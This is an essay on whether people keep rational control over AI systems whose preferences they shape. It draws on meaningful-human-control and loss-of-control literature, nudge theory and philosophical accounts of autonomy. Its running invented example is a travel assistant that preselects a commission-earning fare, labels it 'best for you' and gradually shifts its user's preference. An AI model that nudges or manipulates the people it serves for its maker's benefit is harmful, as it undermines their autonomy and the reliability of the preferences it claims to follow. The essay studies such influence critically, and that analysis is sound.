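# Nudging, Coercion and Rational Control over AI Systems

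## What it means for people to control an AI system through their preferences

People steer many AI systems by expressing preferences. A user types an instruction, rates an answer or picks one suggestion over another, and the developer or the software itself then adjusts the system to fit. A preference here is a ranking of one option over another, which may or may not show in what a person chooses or says. A weakness of control through preferences is that the system also words, orders and presets the options people see, so it can help shape the preferences it then follows.

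Suppose a consultant lets an AI assistant book her work trips. She has told it to avoid dawn departures and stay within her firm's budget, and it does both. Before she had the assistant, she bought the cheapest ticket that met those terms. The assistant lists a flexible fare first, labels it "best for you" and preselects it. Its maker earns a commission on such fares. She rarely changes the selection. After six months, she writes in her profile that she prefers flexible tickets, and from then on the assistant books them without asking.

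The consultant is invented, but technology companies do aim to make products of this kind. In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) compare them to a human personal assistant who manages a diary, answers e-mail and buys plane tickets. They see a trade-off in how closely such software should follow its user's preferences. If it follows an idealised version of them, she may find its behaviour hard to understand, but if it follows them exactly, it may miss gradual changes in them or keep her in poor routines. In the consultant's case, the assistant itself may have caused those changes.

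### Causal control and rational control

In one sense, the consultant controls the assistant because she can cancel a booking, rewrite her profile or delete the program. This is causal control, the power to switch off or redirect a system by intervening.

Most writers on the subject think that people need more than this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote for the debate on autonomous weapons, where a standard example is an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The operator helps cause every shot but has no real say in any of them. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, reach a similar view about software agents that carry out long chains of tasks. They hold that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the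 authority to act on it and a procedure to follow. An overseer could have all of these and still pursue aims that the agent had led them to adopt.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast "causal control" with the "rational control" that grounds moral responsibility. They draw a comparison with someone acting under a potent drug or a phobia, whose behaviour comes from their own mind but does not respond to reasons. Beyond such uses, "rational control" has no settled technical meaning. Here it is a working term, in a narrower sense, for the control that stakeholders exercise over an AI system through preferences they formed by their own reasoning and can revise. Stakeholders are all those who use the system, are affected by it, or have a say in what it should do.

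### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, for "meaningful human control," a term from the debate over autonomous weapons.

A system tracks the relevant human moral reasons if it would behave differently were those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, different. A good record does not establish this, because it does not show how the system would behave under other conditions. For example, one image classifier reliably distinguished wolves from huskies, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, illustrate the same point with a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. *Realising Meaningful Human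 Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control on this view as depending less on a causal link between person and machine than on how far the machine's behaviour varies with the person's reasons and goals.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces to an earlier decision. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be incapable of controlling the car at that moment, but the responsibility traces to the decision to drink. With complex machines, it may trace to someone else. A pilot locked into a collision-avoidance system that will not let him steer clear may be responsible if he neglected to check it beforehand. If he did his part and an engineer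 or inspector did not, the responsibility traces to them. The condition can fail without any ill will. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' concern, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. In this case, nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its effects.

The travel assistant meets the tracking condition for the consultant's stated preference, since it would book the cheapest fare if her profile listed that instead. It also meets the tracing condition, provided that someone at the company understands what the ticked box does and accepts that customers may blame them for it. As originally stated, neither condition covers how she came to prefer flexible tickets.

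Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built on a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza that does cover influence on a person's mind. In that theory, a person guides an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Coercive threats, like phobias and addiction, can undermine responsiveness to reasons, while "strong nudging" is among the influences, along with brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, that make the mechanism no longer the person's own. When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the theory to machines, they turned ownership into a requirement that somebody understand the machine, and the state of the controller's own mind became less prominent. Whether influencing the controller's mind defeats control over the machine needs a separate argument.

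They also leave open whose reasons a system must track. The reasons have to be human and relevant in the circumstances, but they may belong to a designer or a legislator as well as to the user, and a system under meaningful human control may serve bad ends. The travel assistant could therefore count as under control because it tracks its maker's wish for commissions, even if that does not serve the consultant. Other stakeholders have even less control, because they have preferences about the system but no way to express them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention pedestrians who share a street with automated vehicles they never chose to deal with, and job applicants who are scored by an algorithm but never see the score or get an explanation.

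### Setting goals and achieving them

A more recent account, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), includes setting goals in the definition of control. They complain that writers who warn of losing control to AI seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. A person, a company or a whole society can have control, and a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. The definition excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that happen only by luck, such as winning a lottery without cheating.

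To achieve a goal, a person needs a means of acting on the world, such as a thermostat or a delivery firm's trucks and drivers. It must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It must also have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and its parts must not work against each other. Setting goals is a separate ability, which includes dropping a goal that has failed or no longer seems worth having. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy. For example, a person wants to be happy, so they want a holiday, so they look for a flight. Chin and colleagues observe that high-level goals rest on beliefs and values that people have not always consciously chosen.

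Influencing a person's preferences can leave her ability to get what she wants intact. The consultant wants flexible tickets and gets them every time, and a more capable assistant would get them for her even more reliably. An auditor who counted only how often she got what she wanted would conclude that she had complete control. The count would rise further if the assistant led her to want things that are easier to supply.

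Chin and colleagues list ways in which AI can disturb the setting of goals. It can draw people into unreasonable goals, as in the cases of AI-induced psychosis they cite, and recommender systems can radicalise users, replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. People can lose control in this way without any AI system gaining it. But Chin and colleagues judge the damage in these examples by the quality of the resulting goal. It is sensible for a busy consultant to want flexible tickets, so on their definition she seems to remain in control. Whether she has rational control depends on whether she reasoned her way to the preference and could still give it up.

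### Ways of steering a person

Four words recur in discussions of such influence:

- **Persuasion** offers a person reasons or evidence to weigh.
- **Nudging** changes the choice architecture, meaning the order, description, timing and presets of the options, so that choices shift predictably although every option remains and none becomes much costlier.
- **Manipulation** works by trickery, by bypassing someone's reasoning or by pressure short of force, though philosophers dispute its exact definition.
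- **Coercion** gets someone to act by a threat, or by an equivalent restriction of options, that leaves no acceptable alternative.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, sort the same territory by mechanism. They consider programs that earn a reward when a user does something, typically a click, and that learn from each response. In their simplified model the program and the user both look for the action with the highest expected utility:

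EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) · U(a, s′)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is the present state of the world and *s′* is a possible outcome. *P* is the probability the chooser assigns to that outcome, *U* is its value to the chooser, and the sum runs over all outcomes. People lack the time and information to calculate this sum, so they rely on shortcuts. A program can steer a user by influencing different parts of the calculation.

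| Way of steering | What the program works on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The actions open to the user | A promotional video that the user cannot skip |
| Deception | The user's estimate of what an action will bring | A link with a misleading description |
| Trading | The payoffs, to the benefit of both sides | A news site that gains traffic by offering articles its readers value |
| Nudging | The shortcuts by which the user decides | Emotional associations or social cues that favour one item |

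Burr and colleagues use "persuasion" for both trading and nudging, meaning any steering without coercion or deception. That is wider than the sense given above, since a nudge need not offer a reason. Their "coercion" is wider too, because their model lets the user leave at any time, and the person faced with the video can close the page. How acceptable it is to leave depends on what the site supplies. This was in doubt in a German competition case they mention, where regulators considered whether Facebook was exploiting people's fear of social isolation to make them accept its data collection, or merely stating terms they were free to refuse.

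A program cannot easily distinguish trading from nudging. If the consultant's meetings often move, a flexible ticket saves her money and the assistant has offered her a fair trade. If they never move, the assistant has used the ticked box to exploit her haste. It records the same accepted booking in both cases. Burr and colleagues describe the general problem: a program that learns from clicks cannot determine whether it is learning people's preferences or their weaknesses.

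### Forming, expressing and acting on a preference

An influence may change what a person prefers, what they say they prefer, or what they do. If six months of ticked boxes have led the consultant to rank flexible tickets above cheap ones, the assistant has influenced what she prefers. If she still ranks cheap tickets higher but the profile page offered her only "flexible" and "premium", the page has distorted how she expresses her preference without changing it. If she ranks cheap tickets higher and says so to anyone who asks, but leaves the box ticked because her taxi is waiting, the preset has affected only what she does.

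These cases undermine control in different ways. If the influence affects how she expresses or acts on her preferences, the assistant receives a false signal and its bookings do not match what she prefers. This is a failure of tracking, which a better question or an empty box would fix. If the influence affects how she forms her preferences, the bookings match her ranking, but more careful questions do not help because her honest answer already reflects the influence.

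Coercion primarily affects a person's actions. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe it as taking away meaningful options without interfering with a person's reasoning about them. They add that a music service does not coerce anyone by recommending songs. Deception changes how a person ranks the available options but may leave their deeper aims unchanged, so learning the truth can restore the old ranking. A nudge may influence only a single choice, or it may change the preference itself if repeated.

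Burr and colleagues draw a related distinction between a program's effect on a user's immediate actions and what they call second-order effects, which are lasting changes in the user's beliefs or utilities. These changes can occur without anyone intending them. For example, a reader picks articles that suit her politics, and the recommender supplies more of them. Her beliefs shift in response to what she reads, and her next clicks train the recommender to go further in the same direction.

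The evidence that Burr and colleagues could cite in 2018 was stronger for software influencing what people do than for it shaping their preferences or beliefs. In studies with 3.5 million people, Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These figures measure behaviour and do not show whether buyers ranked the product any differently than before. A study by researchers working with Facebook found that its news feed only slightly reduced people's exposure to opposing views, and that their own choice of friends reduced it more. Burr and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether such software creates behavioural addiction.

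One can try to separate the cases by removing the influence. If the box is no longer ticked in advance and the consultant goes back to cheap tickets, the preset was probably steering her actions and little else. If she ticks it herself, the preset may have changed her ranking, or she may have learned from experience that flexible tickets suit her. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases. Burr and colleagues add that a user may have no "real goal or intention" in the first place. There would then be no earlier ranking to restore, and deciding whether the assistant had interfered with the user's preference or given her the chance to form one would require an account of what makes a preference a person's own.

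## When a preference is well reasoned and a person's own

Rational control over an AI system requires a person's preferences to be both well reasoned and her own. Philosophers discuss these requirements as part of personal autonomy, or self-government. They distinguish autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the proposed conditions for autonomy into competency conditions, which concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern a person's relation to her own desires and values. If a law student plans her career flawlessly but the ambition to be a judge is really her father's, her preference is well reasoned but perhaps not her own. Her brother may want, wholly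 of his own accord, to sail round the world, but his preference is not well reasoned if he has never asked what he would live on.

### Endorsement on reflection

Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential account of authenticity in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He observed that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also want to be rid of the craving. Someone has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. He holds that her will is free when it conforms to that volition.

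Frankfurt's test cases are drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he hopes the wish to abstain will win. When the craving wins, he acts on a desire he disowns. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires moves him. According to Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, neither man's will is free, because the unwilling addict does not have the will he wants and the wanton has no second-order volition for his will to match.

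An addict who is glad to be addicted is a harder case. On a strict version of the view, he governs himself because his motives are in harmony, even though he could not resist the drug if he tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls such theories "coherentist" and notes that they treat the origin of a person's higher-order attitudes as irrelevant. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) also held that people are autonomous when they identify with the influences that motivate them, but only if the identification meets certain procedural constraints.

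The consultant's case shows why he needed to add something. If a friend asks whether she is content to be someone who prefers flexible tickets, she says yes, but six months of ticked boxes could have produced her contentment along with the preference. Manipulation or oppression can taint a person's judgements about her desires as easily as the desires themselves. Checking the second-order judgement against a third-order one raises the same problem again, as does every further check.

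The word "identify" is also problematic. If it means admitting that a desire is part of oneself, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, nobody is autonomous in her laziness or envy, even though these are often authentic.

Defenders of the approach have answered the regress in two ways, which *Disputing Autonomy* calls structural and procedural. Structural theorists such as Frankfurt and Michael Bratman look for an attitude that ends the regress, such as a wholehearted commitment or a long-term plan. This does not help with manipulation, since a thorough manipulator would leave the victim wholehearted. Procedural theorists, including Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele, place conditions on how the person came to reflect as she does.

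### The history of a preference

Mele's best-known case, from his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, loves it, and reached her values by her own reflection. Beth is just as talented, but after years of equally careful thought she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he arranges for brainwashers to erase Beth's values overnight and install copies of Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to work. She reflects on her new values and endorses them without reservation.

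Ann's and Beth's present desires are indistinguishable, yet Ann's devotion to work seems to be her own, while Beth's seems to be the dean's. Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities to assess her values and keep or discard them.

Frankfurt denied that history matters in this way. He replied that everyone's character has causes they did not choose, and that the important thing is whether they now stand behind it. His reply is more persuasive about responsibility than about control. If Beth wrote a cruel review the next day, we might well blame her for it. But if the dean announced that he would let Beth's preferences set her workload from now on, he would not be giving her any say over it.

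A historical account cannot require people to have created their own values from nothing. Christman concedes as much in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), where he remarks that no person is self-made. Children acquire a language, tastes and a good deal of morality before they can assess any of it. He therefore asks whether the person would have resisted the process. On his account, someone is autonomous with respect to a desire under these conditions:

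- She did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not result from factors that inhibit self-reflection.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, he extended the account from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states.

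Beth fails this test because she would have fought the brainwashers the evening before, and her approval the next morning came from the brainwashing. The consultant's result depends on how she would have reacted if she had noticed in the first month that her assistant ticked the more expensive fare and that its maker earned a commission on it. The preference counts as hers if she would not have minded, because her meetings do move and the ticket had already helped her twice, but not if she would have been annoyed and unticked the box.

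Christman's 1991 version has trouble with people who resent a process but treasure its result. Suppose a boy's parents force him to practise the piano, and he resists every lesson, but at forty he would not give up music. It seems perverse to say that his love of music is not his own. Christman's later version, summarised in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021), handles this case better. It requires that a person would not feel alienated from her basic values and commitments if she reflected critically on them in the light of how she came to have them. She is alienated from a value if she finds that it does not fit her sense of who she is over time. She must reflect over a period of time and in a range of conditions, without other factors distorting her reflection. The pianist can pass this test and still think that his parents behaved badly.

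Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that finding out whether an AI system manipulates its users requires testing whether they endorse their decisions when given the chance to reflect critically, because observing their behaviour is not enough. This test has the same difficulty as the theory behind it, since the influence may have shaped the person who now reflects. Tests that compare approval before and after an influence also face this problem.

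### Responding to reasons

Christman's conditions rule out factors that inhibit or distort reflection but do not specify which factors do so. They therefore do not explain how a cult leader's influence differs from a good teacher's, though both change how someone thinks. Incompatibilists see no difference in principle, because they hold that a person does not govern herself if causes outside her control fully explain her motives, whatever those causes are. This view would make nearly every preference suspect and give no guidance about AI systems in particular.

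Most theorists look for the difference in how the person's thinking works afterwards. On one view, she governs herself only if her motives respond to a wide enough range of the actual reasons for and against what she does. On another, they need only respond to her own reasoning, so that she can evaluate her motives against her other beliefs and desires and adjust them. Suppose a man drives a thousand kilometres to see his sister because he believes that flying is more dangerous than driving. He is mistaken about the actual reasons, but his preference still responds to his own reasoning if he would book a flight after seeing the accident figures.

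Here, a preference is well reasoned if it responds to the reasons a person recognises and she could revise it if those reasons changed. The driver's preference meets this standard. Under the stricter standard, whether a person's preferences count could depend on someone else's view of what is worth wanting. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes the same division over values. Some philosophers allow an autonomous person any values, provided she accepts them on her own, while others treat seriously mistaken values as a sign that she lacks autonomy.

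The more permissive standard has a drawback, because a person who reasons well from false information can be led to whatever conclusion the supplier of that information wants. So it matters what she can find out, as well as how she thinks. A person can also be wrong about whether she is reasoning at all. If her schooling left her unable to question her own attitudes, she may still produce many arguments for them.

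A person's reasons can also be emotional. Critics have complained that accounts based on critical reflection portray the autonomous person as a detached calculator. But the driver's love for his sister is as good a reason for the trip as any, and if his preference changed when his affection did, it would be responsive to reasons.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. Nobody deceived or manipulated him. Jon Elster modeled his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) on the story, and the book made adaptive preferences a standard topic. These are preferences that a person forms because her options are restricted.

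Rubel and colleagues describe an employer who values one employee's talents so much that, to go on using them, he keeps promoting other, similarly qualified people to better-paid management posts. The employee comes to think the posts are unattractive anyway, since they involve a steep learning curve, longer hours and unfamiliar colleagues. They conclude that this preference conflicts with the employee's autonomy because it formed in response to limited opportunity. They also describe an employee who adapts to a threat, learning to embrace unpaid overtime for fear of dismissal.

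Rejecting every preference of this kind would be a mistake. A runner who ruins her knee and takes up swimming may come to love it more than running, and someone who kept longing for everything out of reach would be needlessly miserable. Elster himself distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from "character planning", in which someone deliberately fits her desires to her circumstances.

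The fox has changed his opinion of the grapes without tasting them, while the swimmer can still say that running was splendid and that she can no longer do it. The employee is a harder case, because everything he says about management may be true. One test is to imagine that the employer offers him the job tomorrow. If he would consider it afresh, and might take it, then he has made the best of a bad situation and kept his judgement. If he would reject it with the same three phrases, his preference no longer responds to the reasons he gives for it. Even this test can mislead, since he may have since discovered that he likes his present work.

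Software restricts options in a milder way, by leaving them off the screen. Prunkl warns that recommendation algorithms which preselect content or options can lead people to adapt their preferences to the selection, and that automation bias, the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions, may reinforce the effect. Unlike the fox, who knew about the grapes, a traveller whose assistant never lists the night train may not know it exists, so she does not have to persuade herself that she dislikes it.

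### The part that other people play

A man's partner has told him for twenty years that he is hopeless with money. He can read a bank statement and follow an argument about pensions, but when a decision comes up he defers at once, and he says he likes it that way. Nothing is obviously wrong with his information or logic. On relational accounts of autonomy, he lacks the self-respect and self-trust needed to form his own point of view. According to Paul Benson and others discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other people can keep someone from developing these.

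*Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger claim made by relational theorists. The weaker claim is that relationships and social surroundings cause a person to develop autonomy and help her keep exercising it. The stronger claim, which Marina Oshana accepts, is that a person's social standing is part of what her autonomy consists in, so someone under another's authority lacks it whatever goes on in her mind. Rubel and colleagues offer a case that theorists like Oshana could use. Bari lives in an isolated community with little money and few chances to develop her talents. Her family expects her to look after relatives, cook and obey her husband, but leaves her wide latitude in how she does it, so she makes many small decisions without governing the course of her life.

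The stronger claim has the awkward implication that a woman who takes a vow of obedience in a strict religious order lacks autonomy because of that choice, even if she thought about it for years and talked to people who had left the order. Critics object that such a theory reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist approves of. Its defenders answer that a purely procedural account cannot explain why people value autonomy.

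The causal claim is enough to determine whether a preference is well reasoned. The woman entering the order formed her preference under good conditions, but a person in another of the examples did not. In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine someone raised in an insular religious community whose leaders restrict what members may learn and prescribe roles by gender. As an adult she may have enough money to leave, and nobody would stop her, but she has absorbed the community's view of what options a person like her could have. Rubel, Castro and Pham say she lacks "quality of agency", a phrase they take from Christman. They also caution that an invented example does not entitle anyone to dismiss real people's preferences as false consciousness.

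### Preferences constructed at the moment of choice

All these accounts assume that a person already has a preference, but psychologists have found that people often form one only when asked. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer gamble and then put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had consulted a stored ranking, they should have ranked the same gamble higher both times. One common explanation is that people start from the size of the prize when they name a price, but give more weight to the odds when they choose.

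Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review this research and related findings. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they are told the chance of survival than when they are told the equivalent chance of death. The wording and order of survey questions change the answers people give. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference already influences how it forms.

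These findings strengthen the earlier doubt that the consultant had any ranking for the assistant to interfere with. She may have formed a view while looking at its list, accepted the ticked option, and then liked that option more because she had accepted it. A sceptic can argue that a different layout would have led her to a different ranking, which would have been no more her own.

The experiments do not support such a sweeping conclusion. The reversals show up between options that people find close or unfamiliar, and few people would prefer a small prize to a large one at the same odds, however the choice was worded. Kanwal and Tran themselves describe layers of preference, from passing wants to fairly persistent values. The consultant may have had a firm opinion about wasting her employer's money even if she had none about fare classes.

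More importantly, a preference can be distorted even when the person had no earlier ranking. A jury has no verdict before the trial, but a lawyer who hides evidence still corrupts the verdict it reaches, because he interferes with the jurors' ability to decide on the evidence. Similarly, if an assistant relies on a ticked box and the consultant's haste, she constructs her preference from which option was already ticked. Showing her the difference in price and asking how often her meetings move would instead help her construct a preference from things she cares about.

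Preference-forming capacity, the standing ability to arrive at well-reasoned preferences, therefore needs protection, rather than any one preference. Dworkin shifted his account of autonomy in a similar way in his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. He had earlier made autonomy depend on identifying with one's motives, but in the book he defined it as a capacity to reflect critically on first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. A person can have this capacity and still leave many of her preferences unexamined.

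Rubel and colleagues use "capacity" in a narrower sense, in which a hostage keeps the capacity for autonomy because she could govern herself if released. Hardly anything short of brain damage would impair capacity in that sense. But an ability can also depend on circumstances. For example, a literate person cannot read in a dark room. Preference-forming capacity is this second, practical kind of ability, so an influence can impair it by weakening a person's skills or by removing the conditions she needs to use them. Prunkl notes that people may lose skills when they routinely hand decisions over to AI systems. The ability lasts over time, so a single misleading screen does not remove it, but repeated misleading screens may remove it in one area of life, such as travel, without affecting others.

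### What the capacity requires

The cases suggest five requirements:

- Relevant information: the person can find out the facts that would matter to her, including who gains from her choice. The fox never tasted the grapes.
- Options in view: she knows of the realistic alternatives, unlike the traveller who never sees the night train.
- Time: when a choice matters to her, she can stop and compare.
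- Responsiveness to reasons: if a reason she recognises gains or loses force, her ranking can change with it. This takes enough trust in her own judgement to act on what she concludes.
- Room to revise: she can change her mind without heavy cost, and she goes on having experiences that might lead her to.

People need fresh experience to review their preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Bernard Berofsky observed that some inner states undermine autonomy by persisting in a way that keeps experience from testing them. Software can have a similar effect from outside the person. Once the assistant books flexible tickets without asking, the consultant no longer travels on cheap ones, so she never learns whether she would have missed the flexibility.

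These requirements may seem too demanding. Most people buy tickets in a hurry, know little about fare rules and do what they did last time. Disqualifying them would also be dangerous, because others tend to see people who lack autonomy as candidates for paternalism. A developer could then disregard what customers say and build a system around what the developer decides their ideal preferences are. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) identifies ideal preferences as one possible target for AI.

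The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates basic autonomy from ideal autonomy for this reason. Perhaps nobody attains the ideal. Basic autonomy supports a person's responsibility for her actions and her claim to an equal political voice, so a plausible account of it has to include most adults. The five requirements are reasonable if they describe what a person can do when something matters to her, not what she must do every time. She may follow habit, go by feeling or take a knowledgeable friend's advice, as long as she could reconsider if the habit began to harm her or she learned that the friend earned a commission from the advice.

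A low standard is also a problem, because if every adult met it, we could never use it to show that an influence had done harm. It is more informative to compare a person's situation with a baseline, the situation she would otherwise have been in. The consultant was never an expert on fares, but before she used the assistant she saw the prices side by side and chose between them, and now she does neither. She would still pass any sensible test of basic competence, but she is less able to form a preference about tickets than she was before.

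Comparing a person with her own past works less well for the woman from the insular community. If her leaders gave her an AI tutor that taught only their doctrine, she might know at least as much as before and be aware of at least as many options. To count the tutor as an impairment, one has to say how much information and how wide a range of options anyone should have, and procedural and relational theorists still disagree about that.

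## Nudging and when it becomes undue

The travel assistant made the consultant less able to form a preference about tickets, but it left every ticket available to her, and she could untick the box at any time. Such influences are nudges. People meet them every day in shops, canteens and official forms, and many are harmless, so it is not obvious what makes a nudge undue.

### Three definitions of a nudge

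The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They apply it to any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any options or greatly changing economic incentives. One of their examples is a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level at the start of the queue. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* objects that this definition is too broad because it does not separate influences on people's automatic responses from those that engage their critical thinking.

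The mention of economic incentives also leaves out other kinds of pressure. *Confusing confusion* (2011), an iNudgeYou blog post on the meaning of the term, points out that the prospect of an electric shock or of being shunned can change behaviour without costing any money. iNudgeYou prefers the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch's 2010 definition, under which a nudge neither limits the options nor makes any of them appreciably more burdensome in time, trouble or "social sanctions". Hausman and Welch add that nudges work by using flaws in how people decide.

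Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, does not define nudges in terms of flaws. In his account, one person nudges another by making an action more likely, mainly through "shallow cognitive processes", while preserving her options and her ability to refrain easily if she does not want to act. Shallow processes are fast, take little effort and stop short of full deliberation, though they may include some thought. For example, a campaign in Montana told students, accurately, that 81 per cent of them had four or fewer drinks a week. Students who read this think about it, but follow only one line of thought. Saghai reserves "nudge" for influences that a person can easily resist and calls more controlling ones "prods".

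To compare the definitions, suppose the consultant's assistant preselects the flexible fare, warns her that cheap fares are non-refundable, reminds her that a fare she is holding expires at midnight, and shows the whole office a list of its biggest spenders.

| Influence | Thaler and Sunstein | Hausman and Welch | Saghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: the ticked fare | Nudge | Nudge, if it works through haste or inertia | Nudge, if she could easily untick it |
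| Warning label: no refund | Nudge | Not a nudge, if it only informs her | Nudge, if it works by quick alarm; persuasion, if it makes her think the matter through |
| Reminder: the fare expires tonight | Nudge | Doubtful, since it makes up for forgetfulness and does not use it | Nudge, if the prompt alone is enough to make her act |
| Shaming message: the list of spenders | Nudge on a literal reading, since no price changes | Not a nudge, since colleagues' disapproval is a cost | Probably a prod, since ignoring it takes effort |

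The broad column matches Sunstein's usage. *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* cites him for a list of nudges that includes warnings, reminders, defaults and appeals to social norms. *Nudge* and its companion blog describe a case similar to the shaming message, in which health workers in an Indian village publicly posted children's test results so that fathers would compete to improve them.

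The working definition here follows Hausman and Welch in excluding influences that make an option much more burdensome, including through shame. It does not require a nudge to exploit a flaw in decision-making. Because the list of spenders relies on shame, it is social pressure rather than a nudge, though social pressure can also be undue.

iNudgeYou would add that a nudge must be well intended. This would exclude the assistant's ticked box, because its maker wants commissions, and it would settle by definition a matter that needs argument. Thaler and Sunstein do not restrict the word in this way, and the editor of their blog gives shop layouts and most consumer marketing as examples of nudging for the nudger's own benefit.

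### Hard to resist

According to *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, most scholars neither accept nor reject nudging outright. The debate has moved towards three conditions for permissible nudging: the nudge must be easy to resist, transparent and compatible with rationality.

Saghai analyses easy resistance as being able to notice the pressure and hold back the response it prompts, with nothing in one's circumstances making either much harder. Noticing need not begin with deliberate thought. In Saghai's reply to his critics, *The concept of nudge and its moral significance* (2013), a cyclist riding on autopilot suddenly notices something odd on the road and starts to pay attention. A traveller who cares about prices may notice an expensive preselected fare in the same way.

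This alarm depends on a conflict between the nudge and something the person already wants or believes. Saghai considers a default in the American Medicare programme that gives patients generic medicine unless they ask for the brand name. The default counters the habits of patients who pick brand names for no good reason, and it helps those who would like generics but do not know what they are called. Other patients have no relevant preference, goal or belief, and the default may give them one. It makes little sense to ask whether they could easily resist if they did not want the generic, since they have no view for the nudge to conflict with. Saghai held in his original article that the test does not apply to such cases, but in his reply he allowed that these nudges may or may not be easy to resist.

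*Nudgeability*, a review by de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), supports part of this account. It found that personal preferences limit the effect of nudges, and concluded that nudges cannot get people to do something they do not want to do. By that conclusion, a nudge would not get a vegetarian to order steak. This limit may protect the consultant less, because she may have had no opinion about fare classes until the assistant showed her some.

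An influence can also be hard to resist without being undue. *Nudge* describes doctors who take a deposit from patients and return it in instalments as the patients lose weight or stop smoking. Patients sign up because the potential loss makes it painful to abandon the effort. The arrangement protects a preference they reached by their own reasoning. By contrast, the consultant could untick the box with one click, but she still lost the habit of comparing prices.

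### Hidden from the person

In one experiment, researchers falsely suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Participants then liked asparagus more and were willing to pay more for it. The philosopher Luc Bovens thinks the participants could easily tell that someone was pressuring them, even if they could not tell that the memory was false. Saghai disagrees, because the researchers presented their questionnaires as a study of food preferences and personality. Saghai's argument is stronger, since people do not guard against influence they have no reason to suspect.

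One influential theory defines manipulation as influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes this theory to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum.

*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2009) distinguishes the transparency of a policy from the transparency of each nudge. If a government announced that it puts subliminal images in television programmes, its policy would be transparent even though no viewer could detect the images. It could instead attach a notice to every nudge, but this might stop some of them from working. Bovens proposed a standard between these two, that a watchful person should be able to spot each nudge when she meets it. Subliminal images fail this standard, but salad placed at eye level in a canteen meets it, because a customer who knows how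 canteens work can see why it is there.

Some nudges that people rarely notice are still harmless. *Models of Cognition and Their Applications in Behavioral Economics* describes a study in restaurants that switched to buffet plates three centimetres smaller, or put up a message saying it was fine to visit the buffet several times. Food waste fell by 20 per cent. Few diners would notice the smaller plates, but anyone still hungry would know it and could go back for more.

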